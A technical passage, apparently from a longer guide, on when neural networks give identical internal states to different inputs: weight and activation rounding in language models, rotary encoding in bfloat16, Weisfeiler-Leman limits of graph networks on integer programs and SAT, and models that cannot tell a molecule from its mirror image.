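Rounding the weights produces a slightly different model, which can still compute its states with high precision. In the three models that Nikolaou and colleagues tested at both 8 and 4 bits, the smallest distance between last states was larger than before rounding. Rounding the activations makes the states themselves less precise, so two different states can become identical. A developer who reads that a model runs "at 4 bits" therefore needs to know whether this describes the weights, the activations or both.

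Von Strauss gives a simple condition for safe rounding. If the two closest states are a distance m apart, no two states can meet as long as each moves by less than m/2. For a state with d numbers on a grid with spacing s, rounding moves each number by at most s/2 and the whole state by at most √d × s/2. Rounding therefore cannot cause a collision among the tested prompts if

s < m/√d.

For Llama-3.1-8B, √d is 64, so states are guaranteed to stay distinct if the grid spacing is less than 1/64 of the smallest distance between them. They may also stay distinct on a coarser grid. The collisions at 4 bits were mostly in the deeper layers, where the spacing does not meet this condition.

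The figure of 1,713 may overstate the problem in deployed systems. Von Strauss rounded stored activations after the model had finished running, using one grid per layer that was wide enough for the largest value. A few extreme values can make such a grid very coarse for all the others, while deployed systems may use finer grids for separate parts of a layer. But deployed systems also pass the rounded values on to later layers, which this test did not do.

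### Rotary encoding in bfloat16

Rounding can also make a model treat two inputs differently when it was designed to treat them the same. Rotary encoding rotates each token's vectors by an angle proportional to its position, and the attention score between two tokens depends on the difference between their angles. Tokens at positions 7 and 10 should therefore affect each other exactly as they would at positions 107 and 110.

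*When Precision Meets Position* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested this on LLaMA-2-7B by adding the same number to every position in 50 texts of 4,096 tokens. The attention changed in bfloat16 but not in 32-bit precision. In bfloat16, the model rounds each rotated vector before comparing it with others, and the rounding error depends on the vector's actual angle, so the shift in position no longer cancels exactly. Most of the change came from the first token, and the change in that token's attention scores grew with text length.

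This affected training too. Wang and colleagues trained the model on long inputs made up of several documents, with attention only within each document. In exact arithmetic, restarting the position numbers with each document should give the same result as continuing them from the last one. In bfloat16, the model with restarted numbers did better on a test of long contexts. They hypothesize that continuing the numbers hurt performance because the first token of each document then had a different number.

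The model in this test is old, so the size of the effect may differ in current models. But a safety argument that relies on a model ignoring such shifts still needs a test at the numerical precision the model runs at, because the proof of invariance assumes exact arithmetic.

### A counting error that was not a collision

A model that gives the same wrong answer to different inputs may represent those inputs differently. In *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, Venkatesh (2026) asked five small models how often the word "apple" appeared in a list of ten apples. Two of the three Qwen2.5 models answered correctly. Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B answered 8, and Llama-3.2-3B answered 14.

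Venkatesh then trained a linear predictor to read the number of words in a list from the models' internal states, using lists of 3 to 15 words. In Llama-3.2-1B, the predictor was almost perfect at every layer after the initial embeddings, including the layer where the wrong answer appeared. It may have used the length of the prompt instead of a count of the words in the list, because the two rise together. Either way, the internal states differed between lists of different lengths, so a collision did not cause the wrong answer.

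The error arose late in the network. In Llama-3.2-1B, the leading answer changed from 12 to 8 at the processing step in layer 14 of 16, for lists of both 8 and 15 words. Removing this step did not produce the right answer for ten apples, so other parts of the model also contributed. In Llama-3.2-3B, separating the words with commas, line breaks or vertical bars made the answer correct.

The lists used for the predictor were much shorter than the 50 or so digits in the Gemma 7B measurement and the 300 letters that Qwen3.5 failed to copy. So although the study shows that a counting error can have a cause other than collapse, it does not test whether collapse causes errors on longer lists.

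### How to test a model

The developer should first establish which parts of the model carry information forward. The configuration should show how the model encodes position, whether any attention layer reaches the whole text, and the size of any recurrent memory. The developer also needs to know the precision of the weights, activations and cache in the deployed system.

The next step is to write minimal pairs, which are prompts that differ only in a detail the model must distinguish. For a model that reads genetic reports, one prompt in a pair could contain 35 copies of CAG and the other 40. Other pairs could swap two names or change one digit in a long table. It helps to write versions at several lengths, such as 50, 300, 1,000 and 10,000 tokens, and to include both repetitive and varied text. The tokenizer may split a long run of repeated text in unexpected ways, so the developer should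 confirm that the token sequences differ as intended.

Tests should include some pairs of prompts that differ at the beginning, others that differ in the middle and others that differ at the end. Information from an early token can reach the last position by many routes through the tokens in between, while information from the last token has only the route through its own position. Barbero and colleagues use this to explain why Gemini 1.5 was better at copying a zero from the start of a long row of ones than from the end.

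The developer then runs both prompts and records the state at the last position after every layer. Let h and h′ be these two states at one layer. A useful measure is the distance between them divided by their average length:

2‖h − h′‖ / (‖h‖ + ‖h′‖).

The division is necessary because states tend to get longer in deeper layers, which can increase the distance between them even if they are no easier to separate. In a recurrent or hybrid model, the developer should also compare the recurrent memories and the attention caches, because later tokens can use both.

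Servers often process several requests together, which can change the order of additions and therefore the rounding, so the same prompt can produce different states on different runs. Running one prompt many times measures this variation. If the states of two prompts differ by less than that, the deployed system cannot reliably tell the prompts apart at that layer.

The whole test has to run at the deployed precision and again at 32 or 64 bits. Rounding can create a tiny difference between inputs that the architecture cannot tell apart, for example when attention weights that should add up to 1 add up to 0.9999999. A difference caused by rounding almost disappears at 64 bits, while a real one stays about the same size.

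| Result | Likely explanation | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| The difference almost disappears at 64 bits, even with random weights | Architectural collision | Add a start marker or change how the model encodes position |
| The states differ at 32 bits but are equal at the deployed precision | Rounding | Use more bits in the layers where the difference disappears |
| The distance shrinks as the prompts get longer | Near-collision | Add separators, or count with ordinary software and give the model the result |
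| The distance stays large, but the answers are wrong | The model uses the information badly | Change the prompt or the training |

If the model is available only through a provider, the developer cannot see its internal states. Some providers show the probabilities of the most likely next tokens. If these clearly differ between the two prompts, by more than they vary between repeated runs, there is no collision in the last state. If they are the same, there may be a collision, or the states may differ without affecting these probabilities. The developer can then still measure the length at which answers start to fail, and keep inputs in real use well below it.

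## Checking graph neural networks

A graph is a set of nodes connected by edges, such as atoms connected by bonds or bank accounts connected by payments. Most neural networks that take graphs as input give the same output for certain pairs of different graphs, whatever the networks' weights. These architectural collisions are easier to find than those in a language model, because a short algorithm can look for them without running the network.

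### How message passing works

Most graph networks use message passing. Each node v starts with a state s(v), a list of numbers that describes it, such as the element of an atom. In every layer, each node collects the states of its neighbours and uses them to update its own:

s′(v) = U(s(v), A(states of v's neighbours)).

The function A combines the neighbours' states into one list of numbers, and U computes the new state. Training adjusts both functions, which are the same for every node. The result of A must not depend on the order of the neighbours, because a graph does not order them. After the last layer, the network combines the states of all nodes, for example by adding them, and computes its output from the result.

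This design makes the output independent of how the nodes are numbered. Graphs that differ only in their numbering are called isomorphic, and a collision between them is desirable. But the design also causes collisions between some graphs that are not isomorphic.

### The WL test

The Weisfeiler-Leman (WL) test, a procedure from 1968, compares two graphs by colouring their nodes:

1. Give every node the same colour. If the nodes have features, such as chemical elements, use one colour for each feature.
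2. For each node, write down its colour and the colours of its neighbours, including repeats. Give two nodes the same new colour only if these descriptions match.
3. Repeat step 2 until a round no longer splits any group of nodes with the same colour.
4. Count the nodes of each colour in both graphs. If the counts differ, the graphs are not isomorphic. If the counts are equal, the graphs may be isomorphic, or they may be different graphs that the test cannot separate.

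The table compares two graphs, a ring of six nodes and a pair of separate triangles, with a path formed by removing one edge from the ring.

| | Six-node ring | Two triangles | Six-node path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting colours | 6 blue | 6 blue | 6 blue |
| Descriptions | 6 × "blue, two blue neighbours" | 6 × "blue, two blue neighbours" | 4 × "blue, two blue neighbours", 2 × "blue, one blue neighbour" |
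| New colours | 6 green | 6 green | 4 green, 2 red |

One round separates the path from the other two graphs. In the ring and the triangles, every node still has the same colour, so the procedure stops without separating them.

A person can see the difference by following the edges. In a triangle, a message that takes three steps around the loop returns to the node that sent it, while in the ring it reaches the opposite node. But the messages do not identify their sender, so the receiving node cannot distinguish the two cases.

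The test can also fail to tell connected graphs apart. Decalin is a molecule with two six-carbon rings that share a bond, and bicyclopentyl has two five-carbon rings with a bond between them. In both, the test sorts the carbon atoms into the same three groups: two atoms with three carbon neighbours, four atoms next to those two, and four atoms further away. The hydrogen atoms match as well, so a network that receives only the atoms and bonds has to predict the same properties for both molecules.

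### Why the test bounds the network

If the WL test cannot separate two graphs, no message-passing network can. The proof shows, layer by layer, that two nodes with the same colour after t rounds of the test have the same state after t layers of the network.

Before the first layer, nodes with the same colour have the same features and therefore the same state. Suppose the claim holds after t layers, and take two nodes with the same colour after t + 1 rounds. By the colouring rule, they also had the same colour after t rounds, and their neighbours' colours matched. Their states after t layers are therefore the same, and so are the collections of their neighbours' states. A and U receive the same inputs for both nodes, so the new states are also equal.

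Two graphs with the same number of nodes of each colour therefore end with the same collection of states. Any way of combining the states that ignores their order then gives the same output for both graphs. This holds whatever the weights are, so the collision is architectural.

Conversely, if the test separates two graphs, some sufficiently flexible message-passing network does too. Zopf notes that the GIN design can match the test exactly, while other common designs may be weaker. For example, a network that only averages its nodes' states cannot distinguish one triangle from two, although the test separates them by counting nodes.

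### A solvable and an unsolvable problem that collide

Suppose each node in the example is a radio transmitter, and each edge joins two transmitters that would interfere on the same channel. There are two channels, 0 and 1. If x_i is the channel of transmitter i, each edge adds the condition

x_i + x_j = 1, with x_i and x_j in {0, 1}.

The ring has a solution in which the channels alternate 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1. The triangles have no solution, since adding the three conditions of one triangle gives 2(x₁ + x₂ + x₃) = 3, which is impossible because the left side is even.

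This is an integer program, a problem that asks for whole numbers satisfying a list of linear conditions. In *On Representing Mixed-Integer Linear Programs by Graph Neural Networks*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2022) use this pair to show that such networks cannot always predict whether a solution exists. Each variable and each condition is a node in the graph. Every condition involves two variables and every variable occurs in two conditions, so the test again finds no difference. A network must therefore give the same answer for both problems, and it is wrong about one of them.

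The network cannot produce a solution for the ring either. All six variables have the same colour, so the network must give them all the same value. Setting them all to 0 or all to 1 breaks every condition.

Chen and colleagues generated 1,000 small programs of this kind, half of them solvable. Networks of every size they tried failed to tell the solvable ones from the others. On another 1,000 programs, in which the test gave every node its own colour, the training error fell to zero once the network was large enough.

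In about a quarter of the problems in MIPLIB 2017, a standard collection of integer programs, the test produces fewer than half as many colours as there are nodes. This kind of symmetry is therefore common in problems that nobody designed to confuse a graph network. The figure is not an error rate, because even when a program has many matching nodes, the test may still be able to tell it apart from every program that needs a different answer.

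### Why linear programs escape

If the variables can take any value between 0 and 1, setting every variable to 1/2 solves both problems. The network still has to give them the same answer, but "solvable" is now correct for both.

Linear programs have linear conditions and let variables take fractional values. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2022) proved in *On Representing Linear Programs by Graph Neural Networks* that if no message-passing network can separate any two such programs, then either both have solutions or neither does, and their best achievable values are equal. If both have a best solution, the one with the smallest sum of squares is the same for both, up to the order of the variables.

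This is because the linear conditions still hold when each value in a solution is replaced with the average over all nodes of the same colour. For the ring's solution 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, every value becomes 1/2. The new solution depends only on the colours, so it also works for the triangles. Averaging fails in an integer program because an average of whole numbers need not be a whole number.

Linear programs therefore have many collisions, but none of them breaks a required distinction if the task is to predict solvability or the best value. This guarantee no longer holds if even a few of the variables must be whole numbers.

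### Boolean satisfiability

Boolean satisfiability, or SAT, is the problem of deciding whether a logical formula's variables can be set to true or false so that the formula is true. Engineers use it to check circuit designs and plan schedules, and researchers have trained graph networks to help solve SAT problems. A formula usually consists of clauses such as "x₁ or not x₂". Each variable or negated variable in a clause is called a literal, and the formula is true when every clause has at least one true literal.

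In February 2026, Peltonen and Wattenhofer (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of GNNs for Boolean Satisfiability*, examined which formulas these networks can tell apart. Their simplest pair has three variables:

- **Satisfiable:** x₁ = x₃, x₁ ≠ x₂, x₂ ≠ x₃. One solution is true, false, true.
- **Unsatisfiable:** x₁ = x₃, x₁ ≠ x₂, x₂ = x₃. The two equalities make all three variables equal, which contradicts x₁ ≠ x₂.

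This pair of formulas is the ring and the triangles in another form. Each condition becomes two clauses; for example, x₁ ≠ x₂ becomes "x₁ or x₂" and "not x₁ or not x₂". If the six literals are nodes and the six clauses are edges, the first formula gives a ring in the order x₁, x₂, x₃, not x₁, not x₂, not x₃. The second gives one triangle of x₁, x₂ and not x₃, and another of their negations. The networks also receive a link between each literal and its negation, but every literal has exactly one such link, so these links don't change the colours.

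The problem extends to much larger formulas. Peltonen and Wattenhofer define a class in which every clause has three literals and every literal occurs in three clauses. The WL test cannot separate any two formulas in this class that have the same number of variables, so a message-passing network gives both the same answer. Yet deciding whether a formula in this class is satisfiable is NP-complete, meaning as hard as SAT in general.

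### Why no level of the hierarchy is enough

Stronger versions of the test assign colours to groups of nodes. One version, k-WL, gives every ordered list of k nodes an initial colour based on which of them are connected. Each round then updates a list's colour using the colours of the lists formed by replacing one of its nodes with each node of the graph in turn. 3-WL separates the ring from the triangles before the first round, because only the triangles contain three nodes that are all connected to one another. Papers number the levels in two ways, and older work often refers to 3-WL as 2-WL.

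Peltonen and Wattenhofer proved that no fixed level of the WL hierarchy is enough for SAT. For every n, they construct a satisfiable and an unsatisfiable formula that n-WL cannot separate, each with a number of variables and clauses proportional to n. The construction builds on graphs that Jin-Yi Cai, Martin Fürer and Neil Immerman published in 1992.

The first formula represents a problem about four towns joined by six roads, one between each pair. Every road must be made one-way so that each town has an even number of outgoing roads. This can be done by giving three towns two outgoing roads each and the fourth none. The second formula represents the same problem, except that one road must count as outgoing at both ends or at neither. This is impossible because the four towns' counts then add up to 7 or 5, and four even numbers cannot add up to an odd number.

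Detecting the unusual road requires a count over the whole map, because every small part looks the same in both versions. The higher levels of the test still work on a map with four towns. But on large, well-connected maps, the level needed to separate the two formulas grows with the number of towns.

Some solvers set one variable at a time and run the network again after each step. This separates the three-variable pair, because marking x₁ as true gives the nodes around it new colours. It can fail to separate the harder pairs even after several variables are set. If 20-WL cannot separate two formulas, then every assignment to at most nine variables in one formula has a matching assignment in the other, and an ordinary message-passing network cannot tell the two resulting formulas apart.

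### Formulas that the test can separate

Peltonen and Wattenhofer also identify families of formulas on which the test succeeds. 4-WL separates every planar formula from every other formula. A formula is planar if its graph can be drawn without crossing edges. Deciding whether a planar formula is satisfiable is also NP-complete, so a problem can be hard to solve even when all its instances are easy to tell apart. Any formula can be converted into a planar one with the same answer, but removing each crossing adds 9 variables and 20 clauses, and the number of crossings can grow with the square of the formula's size.

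For one kind of random formula with n literals, ordinary WL separates the formula from all others with probability at least 1 − n^(−1/7), once n is large enough. This lower bound rises slowly with n and is only 90 per cent at ten million literals, although the true probability may be much higher.

They then tested whether a network could in principle find solutions to satisfiable formulas. A network must give literals of the same colour the same value, so they added this requirement to each formula and ran an ordinary solver to see whether a solution remained. The satisfiable three-variable formula fails this test because x₁ and "not x₁" have the same colour but cannot have the same value.

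Nearly all the random formulas passed, usually after three or four rounds of colouring. Of 448 formulas from the International SAT Competition, only 234 passed. The competition draws on practical applications, but it chooses hard formulas, including some that people designed to be difficult. Of the 35 scheduling formulas, 28 failed, as did all 11 in one of the two multiplier-circuit families, so the failures were not limited to artificial puzzles.

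Passing the test shows only that a network's architecture does not prevent it from finding a solution; the network may still not learn to do so. Developers often train such networks on random formulas, which are easy to generate, but a good score on these can hide collisions that appear on industrial problems.

### The case that collisions rarely matter

However, the WL test rarely fails on the datasets that researchers commonly use to compare graph networks. Zopf examined 11 of them, including datasets of molecules, proteins and social networks. One round of the test separated all the non-isomorphic graphs in eight datasets. Three rounds did so in every dataset except MUTAG, where the test identified 96 per cent of the graphs.

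Zopf also calculated the highest accuracy that a deterministic message-passing network could reach on each dataset. This is 100 per cent minus the error floor described in the section on deciding which collisions matter, with the floor calculated over that dataset's graphs. Two of the results are easy to misread.

MUTAG contains 188 molecules, labelled by whether they cause mutations. After one round, the test had identified only 53 of the 164 molecules that have no duplicate in the dataset, or 32 per cent (Subramonian, Williams and colleagues, 2023, *Weisfeiler and Leman Go Measurement Modeling*). Most of the others shared their colours with molecules that had the same label, so these collisions forced no errors. Giving each colliding group its most common label gets 180 of the 188 molecules right, which puts the accuracy ceiling at 95.7 per cent. After three rounds, the ceiling was 100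 per cent.

IMDB-M contains 1,500 graphs of actors who have worked together, each labelled with a film genre. One round of the test identified every graph that has no duplicate, but the ceiling was only 63.3 per cent because the dataset contains 387 different graphs and identical graphs often have different labels. For example, if four actors have all worked with one another, the graph is the same whether they made comedies or romances. Subramonian and colleagues found that even a perfect test for isomorphism would have the same ceiling. A more powerful network therefore cannot raise it, but information about the actors or films might.

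| Dataset | Identified after one round | Ceiling after one round | What limits accuracy | What could raise the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUTAG | 32% | 95.7% | A few collisions between molecules with different labels | More layers |
| IMDB-M | 100% | 63.3% | Identical graphs with different labels | More information about each graph |

A high ceiling is weak evidence that a network will work well. If every graph in a dataset has its own combination of colours, the ceiling is 100 per cent even if the labels are random. Subramonian and colleagues found that knowing which graphs are isomorphic gives almost no information about their labels in these datasets. They conclude that a network's ability to learn and generalize, not the power of the WL test, limits its accuracy on them.

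Both sets of results can be right because they come from different kinds of graphs. Molecules usually contain several elements and irregular structures, which help the test tell them apart. Schedules and circuits often contain interchangeable parts, such as identical machines, which probably explain many of the failures on the competition formulas. Zopf's results are therefore reassuring about using a graph network to classify ordinary molecules, but not about using one to judge whether a schedule is possible.

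### Which graphs collide

For graphs without node features, coverings describe exactly which pairs collide. A graph H covers a graph G if each node of H can be assigned to a node of G so that every node of G is used and the assignment matches the neighbours of each node in H one to one with the neighbours of its assigned node. For example, the six-node ring covers a triangle with corners a, b and c. Going around the ring, we can assign its nodes to a, b, c, a, b, c. Each node assigned to a then has one neighbour assigned to b and one to c, just as in the triangle.

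By a 1982 theorem of Frank Thomson Leighton, two connected graphs collide exactly when they have the same number of nodes and some finite graph covers both. *A Topological characterisation of Weisfeiler-Leman equivalence classes* (Bamberger, 2022) applies this theorem to graph networks and extends it to graphs with several separate parts. For these graphs to collide, it must be possible to sort the parts of both into groups so that all the parts in a group share a covering and each group contains the same number of nodes from each graph. In the example, the six-node ring covers itself and both triangles, so all three parts form one group with six nodes from each graph.

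The theorem also gives a method for making collisions, which is to take two copies of a graph, choose the same edge u–v in both, and cross the two edges so that each copy of u connects to the other copy's v. Every node still has the same kinds of neighbours, so the result collides with the two uncrossed copies. For example, crossing one edge between two triangles produces the six-node ring. If the chosen edge lies on a cycle, the crossed graph is connected and the uncrossed copies are not, so they are not isomorphic. The method also works when nodes have features, as long as both copies have the same ones.

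Bamberger used a more general version, with any number of copies, to build a dataset called GraphCovers. The number of colliding graphs grows very fast with the number of copies. Eleven copies of a base graph with nine nodes and ten edges produce at least 10! (about 3.6 million) different 99-node graphs that all collide with one another.

Bamberger trained five common network designs to recognize three such graphs of 45 nodes each. Each design gave the same output for all three graphs and so got only one right, an accuracy of 33 per cent. Adding each node's number of neighbours to the input did not help, because the WL test already uses this information.

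### Repairs and their costs

A message-passing network can separate colliding graphs if it receives more information or processes larger groups of nodes. *An Empirical Study of Realized GNN Expressiveness* (Wang and Zhang, 2024) tested many such designs on BREC, a set of 400 pairs of different graphs that the ordinary WL test cannot separate. The table gives the result for one network of each type tested.

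| Repair | Why it separates the ring from the triangles | Main cost | BREC pairs separated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Node identifiers | A node can recognize its own message when it returns | Renumbering the nodes can change the answer | – |
| Random features | Random numbers serve as temporary identifiers | Answers can vary, and training is harder | – |
| Substructure counts | The ring has no triangles, the other graph has two | Counting can be slow, and someone must choose what to count | 63.5% (GSN) |
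| Higher-order networks | They process groups of nodes, including triangles | Time and memory grow steeply with the number of nodes | 58.2% (PPGN) |
| Subgraph networks | A node's two neighbours are connected only in a triangle | The network has to process many subgraphs | 70.2% (I²-GNN) |

*Node identifiers* are unique numbers assigned to the nodes. With them, all five networks in Bamberger's experiment reached 100 per cent accuracy on the three training graphs. This repair removes a harmful collision but also gives up a useful one, because the network is no longer guaranteed to give the same answer when someone renumbers the nodes.

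*Random features* also brought the five networks to 100 per cent. Chen and colleagues proved that, for any finite set of integer programs, some network with random features predicts solvability with an arbitrarily small probability of error. They note that using one fixed list of random numbers for every problem makes training efficient but restricts the network to problems of one size. Drawing new numbers for each problem removes that restriction but makes the network harder to train.

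*Substructure counts* suit tasks where an expert knows which pattern matters, such as a ring of a certain size in a molecule, but they are a poor replacement for message passing. Zopf found that counts of small patterns alone identified only 17 per cent of the graphs in NCI1, a dataset of molecules, while one round of the WL test identified 94 per cent. On several other datasets, counting was too slow to be feasible. GSN, which combines counts with message passing, separated none of the 100 BREC pairs that use the Cai-Fürer-Immerman construction.

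*Higher-order networks* imitate the higher levels of the WL hierarchy. The computation they need grows quickly, since a graph with 1,000 nodes has a billion ordered lists of three nodes. Some designs achieve the power of 3-WL with pairs of nodes, which takes much less computation, but the same graph still has a million pairs. Trained networks can also separate fewer graphs than the theory allows. 3-WL separated 67.5 per cent of the BREC pairs, while PPGN, which has the same power in theory, separated 58.2 per cent. No fixed level is enough for SAT, so a higher-order network still cannot tell some larger formulas apart.

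For problems such as SAT and integer programming, it is safer to let an ordinary solver make the final decision and use the network only for suggestions, such as which variable to try first. A collision may then slow the solver down, but it cannot make the solver report that an impossible schedule is possible.

### How to check a system

The developer should first check how the software turns the original data into a graph, because this step can cause collisions of its own. Peltonen and Wattenhofer give an example of a satisfiable and an unsatisfiable formula that become the same graph if the software leaves out the links between literals and their negations. A more powerful network could not tell these formulas apart unless the links were added.

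The next step is to run the WL test on each pair of graphs the task requires the network to distinguish. The test has to start from the features the network receives. In NCI1, for example, removing the atom labels lowers the ceiling after one round from 99.5 to 85.2 per cent. According to Zopf, an efficient version of the test takes time proportional to m log n for a graph with n nodes and m edges, so even graphs with millions of edges are practical to check.

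If the final colour counts are the same, every message-passing network gives the two graphs the same output. The developer should then run an exact isomorphism test. If the graphs are isomorphic, the system needs more information about them; otherwise, one of the repairs above may help.

If the counts differ, the number of rounds matters, because a network with L layers can use only the first L rounds. In one family of competition formulas, those that passed Peltonen and Wattenhofer's test needed about 27 rounds on average. A ten-layer network would have failed on a typical formula of this kind, even though running the WL test to the end would suggest no problem.

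To check a whole dataset, the developer can store each graph's colour counts, using the same colour names for every graph, and sort the graphs by them. This puts colliding graphs next to each other without comparing every pair. The network must make mistakes on any group of colliding graphs whose labels differ. Real data may contain few collisions, so it is worth adding some by crossing edges between two copies of a typical graph and asking an expert whether the results need different treatment.

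If the network gives an answer for each node, the developer should also look for nodes in one graph that have the same colour but need different answers. In a payment network, for example, an account in a ring of six and an account in a group of three may have the same colour, although an investigator would want to treat them differently.

Finally, the developer should test the trained network on pairs that the WL test separates, because the network may be weaker than the test. Tiny differences in output don't show that the network separates a pair, since they can come from rounding. To account for this, Wang and Zhang make many copies of both graphs with the nodes renumbered. They count a pair as separated only if the outputs for the two graphs differ by more than a statistical threshold, while the outputs for two sets of copies of the same graph do not.

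A pass on all these checks applies to graphs whose nodes and edges carry all of the network's input. If the nodes also have positions in space, like the atoms in a three-dimensional model of a molecule, the positions can let the network distinguish some of these pairs, but they can also introduce other pairs that it cannot tell apart.

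## Checking models built to ignore rotation and reflection

A file that describes a molecule in three dimensions lists the coordinates of its atoms. These coordinates depend on the molecule's orientation, but its energy does not. Developers therefore often build molecular models whose predictions cannot change when the whole molecule turns. The simplest way to do this also leaves the model unable to distinguish a molecule from its mirror image.

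### Why distances and angles lose handedness

That simplest way is to replace the coordinates with the distances between atoms and the angles between bonds, which stay the same when the molecule turns. They also stay the same in a mirror. A reflection multiplies every position by a matrix R with RᵀR = I and determinant −1. For any positions x and y, and any bonds u and v,

‖Rx − Ry‖² = (x − y)ᵀRᵀR(x − y) = ‖x − y‖²,

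(Ru)·(Rv) = uᵀRᵀRv = u·v.

The first line covers distances, and the second covers angles, because the lengths of two bonds and their dot product u·v determine the angle between them. A model that receives only distances and angles therefore gets the same input for a molecule and its mirror image, which is an architectural collision. Dumitrescu, Korpela and colleagues point out in *Field-based Molecule Generation* (2024) that many methods designed to ignore rotation also ignore reflection.

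This collision is harmless for a molecule such as water, whose mirror image is the same molecule turned around. But a chiral molecule, like a left hand, cannot be turned to match its mirror image. Dumitrescu and colleagues report that about 27 per cent of the molecules in GEOM, a popular collection of drug-like molecules, contain chiral arrangements of atoms.

A model can also learn to ignore rotation from examples. In *Training Dynamics of Learning 3D-Rotational Equivariance*, Shen, Nowara and colleagues (2025) trained models without built-in symmetry on several molecular tasks. Within 1,000 to 10,000 training steps, imperfect symmetry accounted for at most 2 per cent of the loss on held-out data. The proof above does not apply to such a model if it receives the coordinates themselves.

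### When handedness matters

A model that receives only the distances and angles within each molecule has to predict the same opioid activity for dextromethorphan and its mirror image, levomethorphan. Levomethorphan is an opioid. Dextromethorphan is a cough suppressant that Americans have been able to buy without a prescription since 1958, according to *Dextromethorphan*, a case study of the drug. *Dextromethorphan-Bupropion-Esketamine Triadic Pharmacology* reports that it does not appreciably activate the mu-opioid receptor, the main target of morphine. The two forms do not convert into each other in the body, because this would require breaking carbon bonds in a rigid system of rings.

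Thalidomide is a more famous example but a less clear one. *GSF-χ* (Xie, Wang and Qiu, 2026) cites a finding that one form of the drug binds cereblon, a protein through which it acts, about ten times more strongly than the other. But the two forms convert into each other in the body, so a patient who takes one is exposed to both.

The mirror-image forms of a drug can act differently because proteins are chiral too, and the body does not contain mirrored proteins to match the mirrored drug. Giving the model both the drug and the protein, including the distances between their atoms, removes the collision. Replacing only the drug with its mirror image changes some of those distances, so the model can tell the two forms apart even if it ignores reflections of the drug and protein together.

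Whether a reflection should change the model's prediction depends on the property being predicted. Some of the properties below come from a circular dichroism spectrum, which shows how differently a molecule absorbs left and right circularly polarized light.

| Property | Correct result for the mirror image |
|---|---|
| Energy of the molecule on its own | The same |
| Number and position of the peaks in the spectrum | The same |
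| Whether each peak points up or down | Reversed |
| Direction in which the molecule rotates polarized light | Reversed |
| Strength of binding to a human protein | Someone has to measure it |

If a molecule rotates polarized light by 50 degrees, its mirror image rotates it by −50 degrees. A model built to ignore reflection must predict the same value for both. The lowest mean squared error it can achieve on the pair is 2,500, by predicting 0.

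### Tests of handedness

Chemists label a chiral centre, usually a carbon atom with four different neighbours, as R or S. They rank the neighbours and view the centre with the lowest-ranked one pointing away from the viewer. If the path from the first to the second to the third neighbour runs clockwise, the centre is R; otherwise it is S. Reflecting the molecule swaps the labels. Ordinary software can apply this rule without a neural network, but the task is a convenient test of whether a network can represent handedness at all.

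In *Chi-Geometry*, Weaver and Lupo Pasini (2025) generated artificial structures with one chiral centre each. They chose the node types and positions at random so that a network could not guess the label from, say, the elements present. Each network had to label every node as R, S or not chiral. The table shows the results for the easiest version, in which the centre's direct neighbours determine the label.

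| Network | Can it represent handedness? | Correct on R | Correct on S |
|---|---|---|---|
| DimeNet++ | No, it receives only distances and angles | 51% | 49% |
| SE(3)-Transformer | No, the tested version ignores reflection | 38% | 41% |
| Plain message-passing network | Yes, it receives coordinates | 58% | 42% |
| E3NN with local connections | Yes, its internal quantities can change sign in a mirror | 95% | 99% |

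The bound for colliding inputs limits the sum of the two scores to 100 per cent for any network that cannot separate mirror images. DimeNet++ reaches this limit. The SE(3)-Transformer falls below it because it also mislabelled some nodes as chiral or not chiral. Its name is misleading here because SE(3) is the standard symbol for rotations and shifts without reflections, while E(3) includes reflections.

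The plain network's scores also add up to 100 per cent, although nothing in its design prevents it from separating mirror images. Removing an invariance is therefore necessary, but it doesn't guarantee that a model will learn the distinction. This network had to learn both to ignore rotation and to detect reflection from 20,000 structures in random orientations. It might succeed with more data, but a developer can't assume that it will.

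Even the local E3NN did well only in the easiest version. When the nodes that determined the label were two steps from the centre, it scored 65 and 33 per cent, no better than guessing. Weaver and Lupo Pasini then connected every node to every other and added a record of the original connections. The fully connected model scored at least 97 per cent on both labels at up to nine steps, but its training time rose from about 2 hours at one step to 59 hours at nine.

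An earlier study by Alex Morehead and Jianlin Cheng found that DimeNet++ labelled 65.7 per cent of real chiral molecules correctly. This need not contradict the proof, because the network may have used other patterns in the data. For example, nearly all the chiral amino acids in human proteins are S, so a network that recognizes an amino acid can label it S without detecting its handedness. Weaver and Lupo Pasini attribute the result to correlations of this kind, and it disappeared on their randomized structures. Xie and colleagues still list the 65.7 per cent in a results table from September 2026. A test set containing both mirror images of every molecule would have prevented the problem, because a model that ignores reflection cannot score above 50 per cent on it.

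To represent handedness without depending on orientation, a model needs a quantity that stays the same under rotation but changes sign under reflection, such as the triple product a·(b × c) of three arrows. For arrows of length 1 along the x, y and z axes, the product is 1. Reversing the arrow along z changes it to −1, although the arrows' lengths and the angles between them stay the same. *Learning Molecular Chirality via Chiral Determinant Kernels* (2026) computes such a product for each chiral centre. *Learning 3D Representations of Molecular Chirality with Invariance to Bond Rotations* (Adams, Pattanaik and Coley, 2021) uses torsion angles, which measure the twist around a bond and change sign under reflection.

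A design that handles reflections can still lack the operation it needs to tell mirror images apart. *Spin-Weighted Spherical Harmonics Enable Complete and Scalable E(3)-Equivariant Networks* (2026) describes a test with eight shapes, each built from four cubes, two of which are mirror images of each other. One equivariant design never exceeded 75 per cent accuracy, the score for recognizing the other six shapes but neither of the mirror images.

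A model can represent handedness and still make poor predictions. The model by Xie and colleagues labelled 99.9 per cent of molecules correctly as R or S, but on a set of about 20,000 molecules with chiral centres, it predicted 53.8 per cent of the peak directions correctly, little better than the roughly 50 per cent expected from guessing.

### Structures with matching neighbourhoods

Many molecular models use a cutoff, so each atom exchanges messages only with atoms within a certain distance. The cutoff causes collisions between shapes that are not mirror images. In the two shapes below, all lines have the same length and all corners are right angles.

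```
o           o        o
|           |        |
o---o---o---o        o---o---o---o
                                 |
                                 o
```

If the lines have length 1, the two end points are 3 apart in the left shape and about 3.6 apart in the right one. But if only points joined by a line exchange messages, every point in the left shape has a matching point in the right shape, with the same distances to its neighbours and the same angle between them. A model that passes on only distances, angles and numbers computed from them therefore gives both shapes the same output, however many layers it has.

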